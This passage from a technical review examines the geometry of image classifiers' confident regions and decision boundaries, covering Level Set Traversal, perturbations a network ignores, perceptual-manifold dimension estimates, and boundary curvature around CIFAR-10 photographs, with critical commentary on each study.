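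The other main dispute is whether certified robustness must reduce accuracy. Mangal and colleagues argue that a classifier can in principle be accurate, robust and certifiable with little computation. Klas Leino, one of those colleagues, proved in 2023 that if images of different classes are always at least 2ε apart, some function classifies them all correctly and has a Lipschitz certificate of exactly the right size at every point. This is good evidence against a fundamental barrier, but finding such a function may take a much larger network than ordinary robustness does. The result also assumes that new images are as well separated as those in existing datasets.

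A larger certified radius is more useful only as long as people would give every image within it the same label. The l2 radii of 0.5 to 3 certified on ImageNet are well below the distance of 19 at which Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, although much smaller changes may be enough to alter the true label of some images.

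## From 2023: measuring the regions a classifier labels with confidence

A certificate covers a small ball around one image, but the region in which a classifier stays confident can extend much further. Since 2023, researchers have measured these regions by tracing paths through them, counting the directions in which they extend, and locating their edges near ordinary photographs. Some of the results seem to conflict on what adversarial training does.

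### From a goose to a terrier at constant confidence

A level set contains all the images to which a classifier gives a label the same confidence, and a small step perpendicular to the confidence gradient stays on it. Balasubramanian and colleagues built an algorithm on this fact, called Level Set Traversal. It starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image of another class, such as a Scottish terrier. On ImageNet, it repeats these steps up to 400 times:

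1. Subtract the current image from the target to get the direction of travel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the label "goose", and remove the part of the direction that is parallel to it.
3. Move 1% of the way along the remaining direction.
4. Change each pixel value by at most 0.002 in the direction that raises the "goose" confidence, to make up for any confidence lost because the level set curves.
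5. Stop if the confidence is more than 20 percentage points below the source image's.

Step 2 removes only one direction out of 150,528, so it hardly slows progress toward the target. With no slowdown at all, the distance to the target after 400 steps would be 4.9% of the distance after 100 steps. For an ordinary ResNet-50 it was 5.7%. The typical difference per pixel value fell from 0.141 to 0.008, which is about two brightness levels, and the network still confidently labeled the picture a goose. The correction in step 4 matters more, since without it the typical difference at the end was 0.093.

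The final image shows both kinds of error. Its true label differs from the goose's, but the classifier still labels it a goose. It is also almost identical to the terrier photograph, so the wrong label makes it an ordinary adversarial perturbation of the terrier. For a standard network, we therefore learn little from the final image alone that we would not learn from a targeted attack on the terrier.

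The ordinary ResNet-50 kept an average confidence of 96% in the source label along a straight line from the source image to the endpoint. Targeted attacks don't produce such lines. Balasubramanian and colleagues attacked an image until the network gave it another image's label, then measured confidence in that label along the line between the two images. Over 1,000 pairs, the median confidence dropped to nearly zero partway along.

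They describe the confident region as star-like, with straight limbs reaching from the source image towards images of other classes. Confidence collapses even slightly past the end of each limb. They suggest that there may be as many limbs as there are images in all other classes, extrapolating from five random targets for each of about 1,000 source images.

Straight limbs are less surprising in a space with so many dimensions. Within each linear region of a ReLU network, a given score changes along only one direction. A line that crosses n regions can leave the score unchanged if it is perpendicular to those n directions. In 3,072 dimensions, at least 2,972 independent directions remain for a line that crosses 100 regions.

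### Triangles between three images

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested whether the region is wide as well as long by drawing triangles with corners at the source image and two endpoints for different targets. They sampled 66 points in each triangle and counted those where confidence in the source label was at most 10 percentage points lower than at the source image. The table also gives the typical difference per pixel value between endpoint and target. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, and the last two networks come from the TRADES paper and a 2020 paper by Dongxian Wu and colleagues.

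| Network | Difference from target, in brightness steps | Confidence in source image | Average along straight lines | Share of triangle within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ordinary | 2 | 99% | 96% | 51% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, adversarial | 7 | 88% | 93% | 79% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, ordinary | 3 | 85% | 94% | 67% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, adversarial | 12 | 76% | 73% | 43% |
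| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 99% | 99% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 28 | 75% | 88% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Wu | 32 | 63% | 77% | 99.7% |

They conclude that adversarial training makes networks more insensitive over regions far larger than the training budget. The ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10 results support this, but the DeiT-S result contradicts it at this tolerance. With a tolerance of 30 points, the two versions of DeiT-S are about level, at 76% with adversarial training and 73% without.

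The comparison isn't quite fair, because the triangles for adversarially trained networks have corners further from the targets, which makes them smaller and easier to fill. When the algorithm stopped after 100 steps on the ordinary ResNet-50, the share rose from 51% to 88%. A separate test on 500 images allows a rough correction. After 200 and 300 algorithm steps, the ordinary network's endpoints were 13 and 5 brightness steps from the targets, and the shares were 65% and 56%. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a share of 79% at 7 brightness steps, so it does seem to be more insensitive. No similar correction is available for CIFAR-10, where the gap in distance is larger.

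One step of Level Set Traversal takes about as long as one PGD step, so the method is practical for testing. It also covers changes that robust accuracy and certificates leave out, because the goose and the terrier are much further apart than any usual perturbation budget. Training on its endpoints would take a lot of computation, because the image is still visibly different from the target after ten steps, the usual number in adversarial training, so more steps would be needed.

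### Changes with no effect at all

Level Set Traversal keeps the confidence nearly constant. In *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which changes to an input leave a network's output exactly the same.

A linear layer multiplies its n inputs by a matrix A. Adding a perturbation δ to the input x gives A(x + δ) = Ax + Aδ, so the output stays the same exactly when Aδ = 0. By the rank–nullity theorem of linear algebra, the perturbations with this property form a space of

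n − rank(A)

dimensions, where the rank is the number of independent rows in A.

Suppose A has the rows (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and an image has the three pixel values (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The layer outputs 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A has rank 2, so the image can change along 3 − 2 = 1 direction, (1, 1, −1), without changing the outputs. Adding 0.2 times this direction gives the image (0.4, 0.7, 0.1), and the outputs are still −0.3 and 0.8. A larger multiple would also leave them unchanged.

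Nonlinear layers can add to these ignored changes. If a ReLU follows the layer in the example, it turns −0.3 into 0, so the first pixel can take any value up to 0.5 without affecting the result. This depends on the image, because if the first pixel starts at 0.9, the first output is 0.4, and even a small change to that pixel changes the result. One-to-one functions such as the sigmoid add no ignored changes, but a softmax does, because adding the same constant to all the scores leaves its output the same. Later layers can't recover a difference that an earlier layer removed, so the set of ignored changes never shrinks from one layer to the next.

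Chen and colleagues checked this on a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10. As they enlarged a perturbation that the network ignores 32-fold, the change in the output stayed around 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. With Gaussian noise, the change rose from 0.12 to 5.0.

The linear theorem applies directly to the image only if the first layer has fewer independent outputs than inputs. In many convolutional networks, the first layer has far more outputs than inputs. For example, a first layer with 64 filters that keeps the resolution of a CIFAR-10 image has 65,536 outputs for 3,072 inputs, so every change to the image may change its output. Chen and colleagues varied the number of filters and the spacing between their positions to show how the space of image changes that don't affect the output shrinks to nothing. When no such change exists, they look for the direction that the layer shrinks most. In their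 tests, enlarging a perturbation in that direction 32-fold changed the output by only 0.01.

A whole classifier, however, has far fewer outputs than inputs. A CIFAR-10 network turns 3,072 values into ten scores, so wherever the scores vary smoothly, at least 3,062 independent directions leave all ten unchanged to first order. This is also true of a perfect classifier, as it was for confidence alone.

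Chen and colleagues call these perturbations harmless because they do not change the network's output. One application they propose is to hide private photographs by making them unrecognisable to people while a network still classifies them as before. A person would no longer give such an image its original label, so the network's unchanged answer is an error in the sense used here.

The analysis also shows why a perturbation's size can mislead. For any linear layer, a perturbation is the sum of a part that doesn't affect the layer's output and a perpendicular part that determines how the output changes. Enlarging the first part makes the perturbation larger without changing its effect, so a perturbation's size is informative about robustness only when no smaller one would have the same effect.

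### Sampling a perceptual manifold

Salvatore and colleagues ask how much of the space of images a network confidently assigns to a class. They define the perceptual manifold of "cat" as the set of all images that the network labels "cat" with confidence above 90%. They hypothesize that adversarial examples exist because these sets extend in far more directions than human concepts do, so every image is close to every class.

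To sample the manifold, they fill an image with random pixel values between 0 and 1. They then raise the "cat" probability by gradient ascent until it passes 90%, resetting any pixel value that leaves that range. Repeating this up to a million times gives a cloud of points, and they estimate its dimension in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the cloud along its principal components:

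(sum of the λ)² / (sum of the λ²).

Variances of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give 9/3 = 3, as expected for a cloud that is equally wide in three directions and flat in the fourth. Variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 144/84, or about 1.7, because most of the variance is in one direction.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension from the distances between each point and its two closest neighbours. In d dimensions, the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller exceeds m with probability m^(−d). In two dimensions, the second neighbour is at least 10% further away than the closest in 83% of cases, but in 20 dimensions this falls to 15%. The estimate is the value of d that best fits the observed ratios. The method needs exponentially more samples as d grows, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

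The table compares networks with natural images. CLIP is a model that learns to match images with captions, and LSUN is a collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms.

| Images | Pixel values | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
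| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Natural images, LSUN | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |
| Natural images, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | not measured |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured |

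Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. For every image that people would call a cat, there are exponentially many that only the network labels as cats. The samples from standard networks look like static.

CLIP has no fixed classes, so the measurement used a minimum similarity of 0.6 between image and caption instead of a confidence threshold. Natural images usually reach about 0.3 for a simple caption, and white noise about 0.25. The region therefore excludes typical photographs of what the caption describes, which makes its dimension hard to compare with that of such photographs. A caption of random letters gave the same dimension as a real one, so for CLIP the measurement seems to reflect the network's general sensitivity more than any particular concept.

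### Robust networks have smaller dimensions

If the hypothesis is correct, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from the standard one to the 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues. Both dimension estimates fell as robust accuracy rose, although none of the networks had been trained to reduce them. On ImageNet, where they lowered the threshold to 80%, the participation ratio followed the same trend.

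The participation ratio varies a lot between classes. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, it ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and all the samples were unrecognisable. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, it was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and some samples of these three classes looked like the right animal. Even then, the main directions in which the samples varied overlapped with those of natural images only slightly more than they would by chance.

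The hypothesis also predicts that manifolds with fewer dimensions should be further from a typical image. The squared distance that gradient ascent travelled from random noise was near zero for the manifolds with the most dimensions and about 600 for those with the fewest. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. These distances are upper bounds, since gradient ascent may not find the nearest confident image. Gradient ascent also failed in two cases, including the horse class of Bartoldson's network, the most robust in the study, so the data for that network are incomplete.

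### The ellipsoid model

To explain why dimension should affect distance, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the perceptual manifold with a solid ellipsoid that has a random centre and extends in d of the D dimensions. They then calculated the distance from a random point in the cube to the ellipsoid.

1. Each coordinate of a random point has variance 1/12, and so does each coordinate of the centre. The difference between the two has variance 1/6 per coordinate, so the expected squared distance from the point to the centre is D/6, or 512 for CIFAR-10.
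2. In the D − d dimensions where the ellipsoid has no width, nothing shortens this distance. They contribute (D − d)/6.
3. In the other d dimensions, the point is about √(d/6) from the centre, with little variation because of concentration of measure. If we treat the ellipsoid as a ball whose radius R is the root mean square of its semi-axes, the remaining gap is √(d/6) − R, or zero if the point is inside.

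The expected squared distance is therefore approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

A ten-dimensional ellipsoid with an R of at least 1.3 is at a squared distance of about 510. As d increases, the first term falls linearly to zero. Salvatore and colleagues simulated an ellipsoid with semi-axes drawn at random between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. The squared distance fell to about 50 when d reached 3,072. The formula gives only 11 there, because treating the ellipsoid as a ball ignores its short axes.

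A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, and the formula's squared distance of 11 is a length of 3.3. Both exceed 1.74, the maximum length of a perturbation within the usual budget of 8/255. The model therefore explains why confident regions could be much closer than unrelated pictures are, but with these axes it doesn't predict adversarial examples at the budget where standard networks fail. The distances measured for the standard network are much smaller than the model's.

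The result at full dimension also depends entirely on the ellipsoid's size, because the first term is zero when d equals D, leaving only R. The squared distance is about 468 when R is 1, nearly as large as for a ten-dimensional ellipsoid, and zero when R is above 22.6. The participation ratio measures dimension but not volume, so shrinking a whole cloud of samples to a thousandth of its width leaves the ratio unchanged.

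### Whether high dimension causes the vulnerability

Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks can't become robust until their perceptual manifolds have about as few dimensions as human concepts, but a simple classifier shows that this isn't true in general. Suppose every picture is a uniform grey, either dark (all values equal and below 1/4) or bright (all values equal and above 3/4), and a linear classifier checks whether the average value is above 1/2. The pictures vary in one dimension, but the region labelled "bright" extends in all 3,072. Random noise averages about 1/2, so a tiny change can give it either label. The classifier is therefore badly misaligned by both of their measures. Yet a perturbation of 8/255 moves the average by at most about 0.03, which is too little to change the label of any of the pictures. Misalignment and vulnerability may still be linked for photographs,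 which are far more complicated, but showing this requires evidence beyond the geometry.

Strictly speaking, a perceptual manifold has the same dimension for every network. Confidence changes continuously with the image, so any image with 95% confidence is surrounded by a small 3,072-dimensional ball of images with confidence above 90%. The set of pictures that people would confidently call a cat also has full dimension, since adding faint noise to a clear picture of a cat doesn't change what it shows. The estimates of 10, 250 and 3,060 instead describe how widely a particular sample of images is spread.

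That spread depends on where the sampling starts. A million samples of pure noise have a participation ratio of about D/(1 + D/1,000,000), which is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. These are almost the values measured for standard networks. For such networks, gradient ascent reaches 90% confidence after barely changing the noise, so the samples have nearly the same spread as noise. For a robust network, gradient ascent has to move the samples further, and it replaces more of the noise with structure. The dimension estimate therefore partly reflects the distance moved, so the correlation between the two supports the hypothesis less than it appears to. The finding that a small change can make a network confidently label almost any noise image "cat" doesn't depend on the dimension estimates.

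The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks than for standard ones. Standard networks usually exceed it on ordinary photographs, while robust networks, whose confidence is typically 60% to 70%, mostly fall short of it. For a robust network, the threshold selects images that it labels "cat" with more confidence than it does most photographs of real cats. Multiplying all of its scores by ten would bring many more images above 90% without changing its robust accuracy. Repeating the measurements with a threshold set at each network's typical confidence would show how much of the trend comes from this difference.

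A correlation across 18 networks doesn't show whether either property causes the other. Nearly all the robust networks had some form of adversarial training, which could produce both the robustness and the smaller dimension. A better test would shrink the confident regions by other means and then measure robustness. Hein and colleagues came close to this in 2018 when they trained networks to have low confidence on noise. Attacks on noise images no longer made these networks confident, so the confident regions would be much further from those images. But the networks' confidence on attacked photographs was still about six times as high as on attacked noise. This suggests that a network can learn to have low confidence around noise without learning to do so around photographs, although Hein and colleagues didn't measure the dimension of the regions.

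### The boundary around a photograph

Robust accuracy depends on the region around natural images. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues measured the decision boundary in this region in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026). For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they approximated the shortest step that changes the network's answer. They then looked for the shortest one perpendicular to it, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on for up to 50 directions. They compared ordinary networks with ones adversarially trained at an l2 budget of 0.5.

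The distance grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction, mostly over the first few. The table shows accuracy after moving a given l2 length along the nearest or tenth-nearest direction.

| Length of step | Ordinary, nearest | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, nearest | Adversarially trained, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
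| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

Perturbations of length 0.5 made the ordinary network misclassify every image in each of the ten directions. The perturbations became visible only beyond the fiftieth direction for the ordinary network and around the twentieth for the adversarially trained one. Random directions within the same 50-dimensional space usually reached the boundary at similar distances, but Paiton and colleagues could count only those that reached it before pixel values left the valid range.

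These results count against Szegedy and colleagues' early guess that adversarial inputs lie in isolated pockets. They also show where the linear account fails. A step perpendicular to the shortest adversarial step runs parallel to a flat boundary and never crosses it. With ten classes, the correct class can border at most nine others, so flat boundaries could account for at most nine perpendicular directions, but Paiton and colleagues found 50. The boundary must therefore bend around the image.

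They measured how sharply the boundary bends using its principal curvatures, which are zero for a flat surface and larger for sharper bends. The boundary was more curved at points near adversarial perturbations than at points between two test images. For this analysis they used only the ten nearest directions for each of 50 images, and the boundary was more curved within the space of those directions than within the space of random ones. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it, most of all close to them. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the clean accuracy did.

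The bending may explain Sutton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result, in which noise ten times as long as the attack flipped far more images than it would with a flat boundary. A random vector has about √(50/3072), or 13%, of its length inside a given 50-dimensional space. Noise ten times as long as the shortest adversarial step thus covers about 1.3 times that step's length in the space where the boundary is close, which may be enough to cross it. With a flat boundary, only one direction counts, and the same noise typically covers 0.18 of the step's length. Noise five times as long as the step covers only 0.64 of its length in the 50-dimensional space, and it flipped few images in their tests. Their networks were different, so the agreement is only suggestive.

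### Longer paths and fewer dimensions

Adversarial training seems to have opposite effects in two of these studies. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that it usually makes confidence more constant over large triangles between images. Salvatore and colleagues found that it shrinks the dimension of confident regions, which seems to imply greater sensitivity.

Different thresholds explain part of the difference. The triangle tests compare the confidence at each point with that of the source image, while the manifolds use a 90% threshold for every network. Both studies included networks trained with Wu and colleagues' method. In the triangle tests, the average source confidence was 63%, so a point with 55% confidence could count as unchanged. The average confidence over the triangles was 79%. Much of the triangles' area may therefore be outside the manifold, even though the network's confidence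 hardly drops anywhere in it.

The studies also started from different kinds of image. Level Set Traversal moves between photographs and keeps adding small changes that favour the source label. The manifold samples begin as noise, and most never resemble a photograph. A region can be wide in the directions that connect photographs and still be hard to reach from noise. A region with fewer dimensions can also contain large triangles, since a triangle needs only two dimensions and the manifolds of the most robust networks still have about 250.

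Adversarial training could produce both results by making the network's output change more slowly as the image changes. Confidence would then stay near its original value farther from a photograph, so more of each triangle would stay near that value. An image that starts as noise, where confidence is low, would have to change more to reach 90%. The larger change would replace more of the noise with structure, which lowers the participation ratio. If this explanation is right, robust networks should still have lower dimensions than ordinary ones when each network's threshold is matched to its typical confidence, but the gap should be smaller. The adversarially trained DeiT-S had less uniform triangles than the ordinary version at the 10-point tolerance, so slower change close to photographs doesn't always extend across the triangles.
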